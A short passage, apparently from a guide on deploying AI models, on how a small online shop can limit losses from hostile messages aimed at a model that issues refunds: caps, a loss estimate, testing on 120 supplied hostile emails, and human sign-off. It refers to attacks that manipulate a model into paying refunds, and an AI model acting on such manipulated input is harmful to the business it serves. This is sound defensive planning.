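A small firm can also choose limits so low that it needs little testing. Suppose an online shop receives 500 hostile messages a year and caps automatic refunds at $50. Even if one attack in ten succeeded, the shop would lose $2,500 a year. A trade association could supply 120 hostile emails for each member to run on its own system, and checking the results at two minutes each would take about four hours. A firm that can't spare four hours should let the model draft replies and have a person issue the refunds.
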